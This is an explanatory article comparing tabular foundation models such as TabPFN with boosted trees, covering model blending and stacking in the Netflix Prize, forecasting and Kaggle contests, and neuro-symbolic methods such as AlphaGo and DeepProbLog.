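In *OmniTabBench* (April 2026), Jiang, Cao and colleagues found a more even result. They used an LLM and automatic rules to select 3,030 datasets from 8,558. Among the 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN, a boosted-tree model performed best on 31.6%, an ordinary neural network on 33.9%, and TabPFN on 34.5%. They conclude that there is still no dominant winner.

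The near tie is weaker evidence for trees than it looks, because the researchers took the best score from each family, and the trees had three entries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) to TabPFN's one. TabPFN still won slightly more often and had the best average rank, even though the version tested was TabPFNv2 from early 2025, several generations behind the one in the table above. However, all the models ran with their standard settings, which may have disadvantaged the boosted models by limiting them to 100 trees each.

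The collection is large enough to help show which tables suit which model. The tables where TabPFN won had 2,773 rows on average, compared with 6,144 for boosted trees and 8,260 for ordinary networks. Networks did best on tables with many categorical columns, and trees did best on tables with skewed columns that had a few extreme values. The result for trees fits the idea that their splits depend only on the order of values.

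Jiang and colleagues also show that rankings from fewer than 50 datasets can change widely depending on which datasets are included. TabArena has 51, just above that threshold. However, its curators inspected each dataset by hand and rejected about 95% of those used in earlier studies. An LLM that reads only descriptions and column names will let some unsuitable datasets through. TabArena is better evidence of how good the models are, while OmniTabBench is better evidence of how much the results vary from table to table.

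### How new columns change the ranking

Both benchmarks leave out much of a skilled analyst's work, which is calculating new columns from the old ones. In the lender's table, an analyst would add a column for debts divided by income, and a tree could then find the 40% rule with one split.

Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026) automated some of this work in *TabPrep* and tested it on TabArena's datasets. Their program adds three kinds of column. The first combines numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and the program can add up to 2,000 of these. The second replaces categories, and combinations of categories, with the average target for each, or compares numbers with others in the same category, such as a person's income with the average for their profession. The third is for numbers that the program finds behave like categories, such as postcodes, where neighbouring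 values may have nothing in common.

On average, the new columns improved all four models tested: a linear model, LightGBM, TabM and TabPFN-2.5. On 24 of the 51 datasets, one of the improved models beat every earlier model in TabArena. The number falls to 19 if the comparison includes TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, which came out during the work.

LightGBM gained most on the 15 larger tables, where it beat TabPFN-2.5 with the same additions and even AutoGluon, a system that trains and blends many kinds of model. So in the first half of 2026, an analyst with good columns could still get better results from trees than from a leading foundation model. The median training time for a single LightGBM model rose sixfold, a moderate increase.

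This result may not hold against the newest networks. Prior Labs did not include models with TabPrep columns in its September results, and TabPFN-3.5 is more than 600 points ahead of tuned LightGBM on tables of that size. But the extra columns might help TabPFN-3.5 too. On the full benchmark, TabPFN-2.5 with the extra columns beat TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2 without them.

LightGBM's built-in treatment of categories missed all three of the category patterns that Tschalzev and colleagues studied, and only CatBoost learned effects that depend on a combination of categories. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with columns with very many categories, probably because its synthetic training tables had none. Prior Labs has since added such columns to its synthetic tables.

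### Large tables and unfamiliar groups

TabArena's tables have at most 100,000 training rows, and the test rows are a random sample of the same data. Many real tasks are harder because the model has to make predictions for a later time or a different place. A bank that wants to stop fraud next month has to predict it from past transactions, and a hospital may want predictions from a model trained only on other hospitals' data.

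Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, tested these situations on 142 datasets with 100 to a million rows. Foundation models clearly beat all others on half of the datasets, at least matched the best conventional model on another 20%, and clearly lost on 42. Their apparent difficulty with tables that had text or very many columns was mostly an effect of size. After a statistical adjustment, only two properties made a significant difference: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital.

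These findings are more credible because they went against the interests of some of the researchers, who work at Prior Labs or helped develop the foundation models. They also qualify Prior Labs' earlier claim that TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns. On the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows, Purucker and colleagues found that TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 performed far worse than the conventional models.

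TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed the gap. Prior Labs reports that it ranks first on this benchmark overall, and that on tables of up to 100,000 rows it matches the best conventional models for new groups and future dates. The comparison for new groups is not exact, because the company changed the procedure slightly by letting TabPFN see which group each row belongs to. On the full set, conventional models still lead for large tables, future dates and new groups, but the leaders are tuned ordinary networks, not trees.

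### Size, speed and cost

The limits on table size have risen quickly. The first TabPFN handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and TabPFNv2 handled 10,000 rows and 500 columns. *TabPFN-2.5* (Grinsztajn, Bonetto and colleagues, November 2025) raised this to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and TabPFN-3.5 accepts a million rows and 6,000 columns. The first version of TabICL, a rival series from the French research institute INRIA, only did classification, on up to 100,000 rows. TabICLv2, from February 2026, also predicts numerical values and can handle a million rows on a graphics processor with 50 GB of memory.

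Foundation models save time before the first prediction because they need no tuning. At the median rates for the 15 larger tables, tuning LightGBM on 20,000 rows takes about 44 minutes, while TabPFN-3.5 needs about 21 seconds. However, TabPFN-3.5 ran on a powerful graphics processor, and the trees ran on eight ordinary processor cores.

Boosted trees are faster at prediction time. A boosted model with default settings needs only a few hundred simple tests for each new row, while a foundation model has to compare the row with the training table. At the rates in the table above, ten million rows would take CatBoost a little over three minutes and TabPFN-3.5 about 73 minutes. Storing the processed training rows brings the prediction time for a single new row well below a second. But for tables with more than 128,000 training rows, the initial processing time grows with the square of the number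 of rows.

Anyone can use XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost commercially for free. Researchers can download TabPFN-3.5 and companies can evaluate it, but companies must buy a licence to use its predictions in business.

### Do networks still need trees?

The results suggest that a neural network no longer needs to be combined with trees to be accurate on tabular data. TabPFN-3.5 contains no trees, yet in Prior Labs' reported results it beats both tuned trees and AutoGluon, which had four hours to train and combine many models. Foundation models do less well on very large tables or unfamiliar groups, but the best alternative there is usually another kind of neural network.

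These results are averages and may not hold for a particular dataset. Boosted trees were the best model family on nearly a third of the datasets in OmniTabBench, and default CatBoost takes seconds to try. CatBoost is also the sensible choice when a company has to score millions of rows cheaply or cannot buy a licence. Trees may also improve a blend even when they are weaker on their own, because they make different mistakes.

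The 2022 tests identified weaknesses in networks that developers later addressed without using trees. They gave the network ranks, which depend on a column's order, as a tree's splits do, and trained it on synthetic tables with irregular rules. TabPrep suggests that networks in 2026 still benefited from columns calculated by explicit arithmetic, such as debts divided by income. Such a column is closer to a symbolic method than a boosted tree is, because a person can read the formula and apply it to any borrower.

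## Blending trees with networks and the competitions it has won

Averaging a good model with a slightly worse one can give better predictions than the good model alone. Suppose a flat's true rent is 1,500 euros. If boosted trees predict 1,400 and a neural network predicts 1,650, the average is 1,525, which is closer than either. This fails when both models miss in the same direction, so it helps to combine models of different kinds. Competitors in prediction contests have used this for nearly twenty years.

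### When an average beats its best member

Call the two models' errors on a row e₁ and e₂. The average of the two predictions has the error (e₁ + e₂)/2, and the square of that is ¼(e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂). Assume that both models are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many rows. The error variance of the average is then

¼(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical sizes of the two models' errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. The correlation is 1 if the errors always rise and fall together, and 0 if one doesn't help predict the other. The square root of the whole expression is the typical error of the average.

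In the table below, the better model has a typical error of 1.0 and the weaker one 1.1.

| Correlation between errors | Error of an equal average | Best weight for the better model | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.38 | 0.99 |

At an error correlation of 0.7, the equal average beats the better model. At 0.95, the average has an error of 1.04, which is worse than the better model alone. The break-even correlation is about 0.81, but it depends heavily on the gap in accuracy between the two models. If they are equally accurate, an equal average helps at any correlation below 1.

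Unequal weights do better. The best weight for the better model is

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the weaker model gets 1 − w. With this weight, the weaker model is useful up to a correlation of σ₁/σ₂, here 0.91. Above that its weight turns negative. At 0.95 the best blend takes 1.38 times the better prediction and subtracts 0.38 times the weaker one, because the weaker model's error is mostly a magnified copy of the better model's. Few people would trust such a blend, since a small mistake in estimating the correlation changes the weights a lot.

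Correlation matters more as the number of models grows. If n models each have the error σ and every pair has the correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). For σ = 1 and ρ = 0.7, the average of two models has an error of 0.92, ten give 0.85, and an unlimited number would give 0.84. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 reach 0.74. After the first few models, adding a different kind of model reduces the error much more than adding another of the same kind.

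In a film-rating test from the ELF project, a free software library for combining models, a single polynomial regression had an error of 0.87398. An average of 128 copies, each trained on a different random sample of the rows, had the same error to five decimal places and took about 18 times as long to train.

Trees and networks blend well because they tend to make different errors. Trees capture sudden jumps that networks smooth over, while networks follow a steady rise more closely than trees, which approximate it in steps. For rows beyond the range of the training data, the tree repeats its last value and the network continues the trend. Their errors can still be highly correlated on a particular table, so competitors measure the correlation on held-out rows.

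The example's 10% gap is also realistic. In results Prior Labs published in September 2026, tuned LightGBM's error was very roughly a tenth higher than TabPFN-3.5's. With a gap that size, an equal average of the two models would often predict worse than TabPFN-3.5 alone, and giving the trees a small weight would help only if the two models' errors were different enough.

### Stacking

Stacking replaces the fixed weights with another model trained on the predictions of the original models. Competitors call the original models level 1 and the combining model level 2. A level 2 model can learn, for example, to rely more on the network for rows where an important value is missing.

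It has to learn this from predictions that the level 1 models made without having seen the answers. The usual way to get them is out-of-fold prediction:

1. Split the training rows at random into, say, five parts, called folds.
2. Train the boosted trees on four folds and predict the fifth. Do this five times, leaving out a different fold each time, so that every row gets a prediction from trees that never saw its answer.
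3. Do the same with the neural network, using the same folds.
4. Train the level 2 model on a table that has one column for each level 1 model's predictions, with the true answers as the target.
5. For a new row, average the five versions of each level 1 model, and pass the averages to the level 2 model.

Without the folds, the answers leak into the predictions. Suppose boosted trees miss by 0.2 on rows they trained on and by 1.0 on new rows, while a network misses by 0.8 on training rows and 0.9 on new ones. A level 2 model trained on the training-row predictions would rely almost entirely on the trees, so the stack would miss by about 1.0 on new rows, which is worse than the network alone. The developer would not notice until new rows arrived, because the error on the training rows would be low.

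Leaks can be much harder to spot. If an analyst replaces each town with its average rent before splitting the rows, every fold will contain some information about every answer. Information also leaks when one patient's visits end up in different folds, or when a model is trained on next month's sales to predict this month's.

A second way to join the two kinds of model is to feed a network's internal results to the trees as extra columns. A network can turn each piece of text or speech into a short list of numbers, which the trees can use alongside ordinary columns such as age and income. This suits problems that mix raw data with tables. DrivenData's *Winners posts* mention the PREPARE challenge, whose winners detected cognitive decline from speech recordings and from survey answers about people's circumstances. A network is the natural choice for recordings and trees are a reasonable one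 for survey answers, so there would be a reason to join them this way when both are available for the same people.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix started its contest in October 2006 by publishing about 100 million star ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered a million dollars to the first team that predicted further ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. It measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

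Netflix scored each entry on two hidden sets of ratings, a quiz set and a test set. Teams could see their error on the quiz set, but only the test set decided the winner. A team needed an RMSE of 0.8563 or lower on the quiz set to qualify, and 0.8572 or lower on the test set to win.

The strongest single method was matrix factorization, which represents each film and each customer as a list of numbers. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers, but suppose the first stands for humour and the second for violence. A film with the numbers 0.8 and −0.5 is then funny and gentle. For a customer with 1.0 and −0.6, the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, 0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.5) × (−0.6) = 1.1, so it predicts a rating 1.1 stars higher than it otherwise would. Another strong method was the restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that links a customer's ratings to a layer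 of hidden units.

Amatriain's *Big & Personal* gives Netflix's own account of the contest and what followed. After the first year, a team won an interim prize with a combination of 107 algorithms that was 8.43% better than Cinematch and had taken more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix looked at the two best algorithms in it, matrix factorization, with an RMSE of 0.8914, and the Boltzmann machine, with 0.8990. A simple weighted blend of the two reached 0.88, which is about 7.5% better than Cinematch and nearly nine tenths of the improvement achieved with all 107.

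If the blend was an equal average, the formula above gives a correlation of about 0.93 between the two models' errors. Averaging still cut the error by 1.3% because the models were almost equally accurate. Part of the correlation comes from the customers, whose ratings vary from day to day in ways that no model can predict. Amatriain notes that this limit on accuracy was probably close to the prize threshold, which might explain why the last small improvements took so long.

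BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which won the Netflix Prize in 2009, was a merger of three earlier teams. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009), by Töscher and Jahrer of BigChaos and Bell of BellKor, describes much of the work. In autumn 2008, the three had realised that each model should balance low error against low correlation with the other models, rather than be as accurate as possible on its own.

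They therefore trained 101 models one after another. After each pass through the data, the program blended the current model with all the earlier ones and measured the blend's error. It stopped training the current model when that error was lowest. Many models trained well past the point where they were individually most accurate, because the blend's error kept falling as their own errors rose.

They also trained some models on the errors of others, much as boosting does with trees. For example, a method that compares similar films worked very well on the errors of a Boltzmann machine. But this can cause leakage, because a model's errors on its own training ratings are too small. For ten of their predictors, they avoided this by using out-of-fold errors, with 34 folds because they had a cluster of 34 computers. More folds would have worked better, but the computing time rose in proportion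 to the number of folds.

### Trees and networks as blenders

The teams used trees at the blending stage. Töscher and colleagues fed hundreds of predictions from all three teams to several kinds of level 2 model, then blended those models' outputs. The table lists some of the blends' errors on the quiz set, alongside that of BellKor's most accurate single factor model.

| Model or blend | Inputs | RMSE |
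|---|---|---|
| BellKor's best single factor model | ratings | 0.8762 |
| Boosted trees | 474 predictions | 0.8599 |
| Linear regression, with separate weights for 15 periods | 391 predictions | 0.8593 |
| One small neural network | 476 predictions | 0.8589 |
| Neural network on the outputs of 21 tree blends | tree blends and extra features | 0.8587 |
| 1,060 small networks, each seeing four random predictions | 476 predictions | 0.8583 |
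| The team's final blend | about 820 predictions and blends | 0.8554 |

Networks were slightly better blenders than trees, and even linear regression was competitive. The trees were worth including because they made different mistakes. The team's best set of small networks, with a minor correction, had an error of 0.8583, which fell to 0.8569 when the researchers added the network that had learned from the tree blends. Each further addition in their shortlist reduced the error by less than a quarter as much. BellKor had turned to boosted trees in the final month, reasoning that a better way of blending improves hundreds of predictions at once, whereas a new model improves only one, but the change helped less than they had hoped.

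The 18 predictors on the shortlist were enough for a 10% improvement on the quiz set, but the list can make the system look smaller than it is. Eleven of the 18 are blends, and the first blend alone combines 1,149 small networks whose inputs came from hundreds of other models.

The winners also used the second way of joining networks and trees. They took 20 numbers for each customer and 20 for each film from a Boltzmann machine's hidden units and gave these to the trees as columns. This lets the trees blend predictions differently for different kinds of customer. The columns were poor on their own, with an error of 0.9473, but together with the 476 predictions they brought the trees to 0.8598. Trees given only predictions reached 0.8599, so the columns added little here.

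Two of the same researchers, Jahrer and Töscher, later tested blenders more systematically on the contest's data in *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender*. The best single blender was a neural network, which beat a simple linear combination, but a large collection of different blenders was better than the network.

### Learning from the leaderboard

For the final step, the team needed weights for about 820 sets of predictions on the quiz set, whose true ratings they had never seen. They got them from the leaderboard. Let y be the hidden ratings and x one set of predictions, both with the average subtracted. To fit a linear blend, one needs the sum of the products xy, and algebra gives

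Σxy = ½ [Σy² + Σx² − Σ(y − x)²]

The team could calculate Σx² from its own predictions. It knew Σy² because the variance of the quiz ratings was public. The last sum was the squared error Netflix reported after each submission, multiplied by the number of ratings. With enough submissions, the team could fit its blend to the hidden ratings almost as if it had them.

The method is a legal form of leakage. Töscher and colleagues estimated that with 820 inputs, the quiz error would be about 0.0007 lower than the error on fresh ratings, and they reduced this gap to roughly 0.0004 by penalising large weights. The winning entry had an error of 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set, a difference of 0.0013. The target was also 0.0009 higher on the test set, because its ratings were harder to predict, and the remaining 0.0004 matches the estimate.

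A rival team, The Ensemble, matched the winners' test error to four decimals but lost because it submitted about 20 minutes later. The winners' blend had a quiz error 2.4% lower than that of BellKor's best single factor model. The single model was already 7.9% better than Cinematch, and the blend was 10.1% better. Most of the progress in those three years therefore came from better models, but no team would have won without blending.

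### What Netflix used

Netflix put matrix factorization and the Boltzmann machine into service and still used both in its recommendation engine in 2013. Even these two took considerable work, according to Amatriain, because the competitors had built them for 100 million ratings, while Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the original programs could not adapt as customers added new ratings.

Netflix never deployed the final blend. Its engineers tested some of the new methods in it and concluded that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. By then Netflix was also moving to streaming, where it could see what people played, searched for and abandoned. A predicted star rating was only one factor in deciding which films to show first, along with each film's popularity and recency and the variety of the list.

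Netflix deployed a blend of two models, one of them a neural network. It decided against expanding the blend to hundreds of models, which would have improved RMSE by about another 2.7%, because it cared less about that measure than before. The decision therefore doesn't prove that blending is useless outside contests, as people sometimes claim. A bank that loses money on every wrong prediction might choose the larger blend, especially now that computing is much cheaper.

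### Forecasting contests: M4 and M5

In forecasting, unlike in predicting ratings, the rows come in time order and the model has to extend them. The researcher Spyros Makridakis has run a series of forecasting contests known as the M competitions. M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series of economic, financial, demographic and other data, and competitors had to forecast the next few values of each. Its main score compares a method's errors with those of a simple forecast that repeats the last value, adjusted for the season. The simple forecast scores 1, and lower is better.

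Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a score of 0.821. Smyl's method joined a neural network to exponential smoothing, a formula from the 1950s that tracks a series by giving recent values more weight. For monthly data the formula has two parts:

- level: lₜ = α·yₜ/sₜ + (1 − α)·lₜ₋₁
- season: sₜ₊₁₂ = γ·yₜ/lₜ + (1 − γ)·sₜ

Here yₜ is the value in month t, and α and γ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how fast the level and the seasonal pattern change. The program divides the recent values by the level and the seasonal factor, which puts a village shop and a supermarket chain on the same scale. The network then predicts how the adjusted series will continue, and the program multiplies the prediction by the level and the seasonal factor. If a shop's level is 200 sales, its December factor is 1.5 and the network predicts growth of 2%, the forecast for December is 200 × 1.5 × 1.02 = 306.

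Each series had its own α, γ and seasonal pattern, while all the monthly series shared one network. Half of the yearly series had fewer than 30 values, far too few to train a network on one series alone, but a shared network could learn from thousands of series. Smyl's program trained the formula's settings and the network's weights together.

Pablo Montero-Manso and colleagues came second, with a score of 0.838, by using boosted trees in a different role. They calculated 42 features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality. For each series, XGBoost used these features to weight the forecasts of nine standard methods, including a small neural network, rather than predicting values itself. The best single method among the contest's standard benchmarks, also one of the nine, scored 0.897, so the weighted combination cut the error by 6.6%.

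None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat a plain average of three smoothing methods, and only one beat the simple seasonal forecast. Makridakis and the other organisers concluded that forecasters should combine methods.

In 2019 Boris Oreshkin and colleagues introduced N-BEATS, a neural network that uses no smoothing formula. It scored 0.795 on the same data, 3% better than Smyl's hybrid, though the comparison slightly favours N-BEATS because the answers were public by then. The score also came from averaging 180 networks, so it is evidence that accurate forecasts don't need a smoothing formula, but it doesn't show whether they need averaging.

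In the 2020 M5 competition, about 5,500 teams forecast the daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart shops over 28 days, both for each product and for larger groups of products and shops. They also had data on prices, holidays and promotions, so the dataset was much more like an ordinary table than M4's.

YeonJun In, a student in South Korea, won with LightGBM alone. The winning entry used 220 models, some trained on a whole shop and others on one department of a shop, and averaged six of them to forecast each product. Its error was 0.520 on the contest's measure, over 22% below the best standard benchmark. Matthias Anderer came second with 0.528 by using N-BEATS to forecast total sales and adjusting LightGBM's forecasts to match those totals. The third-placed team averaged 43 neural networks and scored 0.536.

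In M5, a hybrid of trees and networks finished between pure trees and pure networks, and only 3% separated first from third. All three entries averaged several models. The result is good evidence for averaging, but it doesn't support the idea that the average must include different model families.

### Winners in 2025

Boosted trees still appear in many winning entries. ML Contests, a website that tracks machine learning competitions, counted 14 uses each of XGBoost and LightGBM and eight of CatBoost among the winners of 2025. One entry can use all three, so these counts can't be added to get the number of winners. They are also weak evidence of how good the trees are, because losing entries used them too. If nearly everyone in a contest on tabular data trains XGBoost, nearly every winner will have used it.

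Chris Deotte's *Grandmaster Pro Tip* (2025) explains how he won the April 2025 round of Kaggle's Playground series, monthly practice contests on the largest competition site. The task was to predict how many minutes people would listen to a podcast from ten columns of data, such as episode length. Deotte works for the chip maker NVIDIA, and the article promotes its software for training models quickly, but this does not affect his leaderboard result.

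The listening time was roughly 0.72 times the length of the episode, and the other columns shifted it up or down. Deotte used this to build models that differed in what they predicted as well as in their type:

- the listening time itself;
- the ratio of listening time to episode length;
- the difference between the listening time and a straight-line prediction from the other columns;
- the length of the episode, which was missing in 12% of the rows and which other models then needed.

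For a 100-minute episode, a model that predicts the ratio might give 0.70, or 70 minutes. A model that predicts the difference from a straight-line prediction of 72 minutes might give five minutes less, or 67. Their average is 68.5 minutes. Both models can use the same kind of boosted trees and still make different errors, because only the ratio model's mistakes are multiplied by the length of the episode.

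Deotte trained 500 models and kept 75, including boosted trees, neural networks, and older methods such as nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar rows. A program selected the 75 one at a time, adding whichever model's out-of-fold predictions most improved the result. The level 2 models were also boosted trees and neural networks. They received the 75 predictions and could also use columns calculated from them, such as their average and their spread, which is wide when the earlier models disagree about a row. At level 3, a weighted average of the level 2 predictions gave the final answer.

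Some of the models also learned from rows without answers. A first model predicts answers for the contest's test rows, and a second model trains on those rows and the rows with known answers. Deotte warns that this can leak validation answers into training. If the first model trained on a row later used to validate the second, its predictions carry some information about that row's answer.

The stack had an error of 11.54 minutes on Deotte's own validation rows and 11.44 on the hidden rows that decided the contest. Choosing 75 of 500 models by their validation scores could easily have overfitted the stack, but the close match suggests that it did not. The article gives no score for the best single model, so it is unclear how much of the winning entry's lead came from stacking so many trees, networks and other models, and how much from the clever choice of targets.

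In the Open Polymer contest, also on Kaggle in 2025, competitors predicted five properties of plastics, including density and the temperature at which a plastic softens, from their chemical structure. The winner, James Day, combined a language model that took the structure as text, a network that used the molecule's three-dimensional shape, and AutoGluon, whose blend includes boosted trees, applied to calculated chemical properties. These parts differ in their input data as well as in how they learn. This is a stronger reason to expect different errors than a difference in model type alone, because each part has information that the others lack or can use only with difficulty.

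### Wins without a blend of families

Contests on small or simple tables can often be won with simpler methods. Deotte won the February 2025 round of the same series by calculating extra columns and predicting the target directly, without the ratios and differences used in the April entry. That fits TabPrep's results, where good columns let boosted trees outperform models that were otherwise stronger.

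The MPEG-G Microbiome Classification Challenge on Zindi, an African competition site, ended in September 2025 with 83 active participants and a prize fund of 5,000 dollars. In a reply to Amy_Bray's *Read Julius' winning place write up!* (2025), a participant complained that the rules had required neural networks, yet the winning solution relied on gradient boosting. The participant thought the data did not suit networks, so everyone who had followed the rule was at a disadvantage. This is one competitor's account, not an organiser's. If it is right, the winner gained more by leaving the network out than the others could have by blending within the rules.

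## How neural networks and symbolic methods are joined

A neural network can guide a search program, generate candidates for an exact program to check, or turn raw data such as pictures into symbols for a logic program. Many systems use more than one of these methods.

### Guided search

A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, so there are roughly 10¹²³ possible games. Go has about 250 moves per position and 150 moves per game, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰. No program can search them all, so programs have to ignore most moves and stop searching each line of play long before the game would end.

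AlphaGo combines tree search with two neural networks, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. The policy network gives each legal move a probability. The developers trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the expert's next move 57% of the time. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. When the developers trained it on whole games instead, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome.

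The search runs thousands of simulated lines of play. At each position in a line, it follows the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N_total / (1 + N(a))

- Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have played move a so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
- P(a) is the policy network's probability for the move.
- N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and N_total is the number for all moves from this position.
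- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

The second term is a bonus for promising moves that the search has neglected. It is large if the network ranks a move highly, and it shrinks with each visit, so the average result matters more and more. Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three sensible moves, and c is 1 (the figures are invented):

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Score |
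|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The next simulation plays B, although A has the better average. When it reaches a position that is new to the search tree, the program evaluates that position by

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one quick game played to the end. A much simpler policy chooses the moves in the quick game, in 2 microseconds each instead of the 3 milliseconds that the policy network needs. If v is 0.2, the quick game ends in a loss (z = −1) and λ is 0.5, then V is −0.4. This lowers B's average to 0.455 and its score to 0.60, so the next simulation plays A.

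When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move its search visited most often. A high average evaluation from a few simulations may be luck, but a move gets many visits only if its average stays high.

The combination was much stronger than its parts. Without any search, a policy network improved through self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The full AlphaGo won 99% of its games against Pachi, even when Pachi started with four extra stones. Inside the search, however, the weaker network that imitated people worked better than the self-play network, presumably because people consider a variety of good moves, while self-play favours a single best one.

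Guided search needs a way to calculate what each move leads to and a clear result at the end. Board games have both, but few business decisions do. However, MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned to predict the effects of its moves without being given the rules.

### Propose and check

In a propose-and-check system, a neural network writes candidate answers and an exact program accepts or rejects each one. This suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a proof may take years to find, but a proof checker can verify it in seconds.

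A symbolic checker makes even an unreliable network useful because it can identify which of the network's attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A network that is right only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

The checker has to be strict, especially on hard problems, where few candidates are right. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If 5% of the candidates are right, about 84% of those accepted are right. If only one candidate in a thousand is right, the figure drops to 9%. A proof checker accepts almost no wrong answers. Software tests are less strict, because a faulty program can pass every test. The interpreter in Program-aided Language Models is not a checker in this sense, because it runs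 any valid program, including one that answers the wrong question.

The checker's verdicts can also train the network. The usual method, called REINFORCE, gives a reward r of 1 for an accepted candidate and 0 for a rejected one, and changes the weights in the direction

r × (slope of log p(candidate))

The update makes an accepted candidate more probable and changes nothing when a candidate is rejected. Suppose a network chooses between two programs, a correct one with probability 0.2 and a faulty one with probability 0.8. If it picks the correct one, a single step of size 1 on its raw scores raises that program's probability to 0.55. AlphaGo's self-play used the same formula, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, learned from a proof checker's verdicts.

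Training a network with rewards from a symbolic checker doesn't require people to label the answers. But if the network never produces an acceptable candidate, every reward is 0 and it learns nothing, so developers start with easy problems. A loophole in the checker also does more harm in training than in use, because the rewards make the network better at finding it.

### From pictures to logic

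In the third mechanism, the network recognises things and a logic program reasons about them. The standard example is a task from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), who introduced a programming language for such systems in *DeepProbLog*. The system receives two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. During training it gets the correct sums but never the digits themselves. The program needs one rule:

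```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, A), digit(Y, B), Z is A + B.
```

In words, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit A, Y shows the digit B, and Z equals A + B. The statement `digit(X, A)` is a neural predicate, a logical statement whose probability a neural network computes. The same network classifies both images.

Suppose the network's output for the first image is 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4. For the second image it is 1 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.7. There are four cases:

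| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |

Two cases give 3, so P(sum = 3) = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54, and 3 is the system's answer.

Suppose the correct sum is 4. The system gave it a probability of only 0.28, so the penalty is −ln 0.28 = 1.27. The only case that fits is 2 + 2, so both readings have to move towards 2. Training changes each digit's raw score in proportion to how much that digit's probability changes once the sum is known. The probability of a 2 rises by 0.6 for the first image (from 0.4 to 1) and by 0.3 for the second (from 0.7 to 1), so the first reading, which was further off, gets the larger correction. If training changed the raw scores by exactly these amounts, the probabilities of a 2 would rise to 0.69 and 0.81, and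 the probability of the correct sum would double to 0.56.

The network also learns from a correct answer. If the true sum is 3, knowing it raises the probability that the first digit is 1 from 0.6 to 0.78, and the probability that the second is 2 from 0.7 to 0.78. Training moves the network's estimates toward these higher values.

In the experiments, DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate than an ordinary network that chose among the 19 possible sums. After training on single digits, DeepProbLog could also add three-digit numbers with a small change to the program, though somewhat less accurately because errors in reading the digits accumulate. The ordinary network could not do this because its outputs were fixed.

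The comparison mainly measures the benefit of being given the rule for addition, which a person wrote for DeepProbLog and the ordinary network had to learn from the examples. DeepProbLog also had part of the solution in another test, where it trained on lists of two to six numbers and then sorted lists of 64 without a mistake. The program already contained a sorting method, and the network only had to learn when to swap two neighbouring numbers.

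### The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner

The figures Mao gave Scientific American (nearly the same accuracy from a tenth of the examples) match an experiment in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019). The paper's system answers questions about CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of coloured cubes, balls and cylinders. It learns from pictures, questions and answers, without labels for colours or shapes.

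In the system built by Mao and colleagues, one network describes each object in an image as a list of numbers, and another translates the question into a short program. "What is the shape of the red object?" becomes an instruction to filter for red and then one to look up the shape. The filter gives each object a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly, so ordinary training can correct the network that describes objects. The translation into a program consists of discrete choices, so that part was trained with rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

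A wrong program sometimes gets the reward by luck. In a picture with two red objects and two cubes, a program that counts cubes gives the right answer when asked how many objects are red. Such coincidences don't persist over thousands of pictures, and the system recovered the intended program for more than 99.9% of questions. However, training had to start with simple questions about at most three objects before moving on to relations and longer questions.

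| System | Accuracy with all training pictures | Accuracy with 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |
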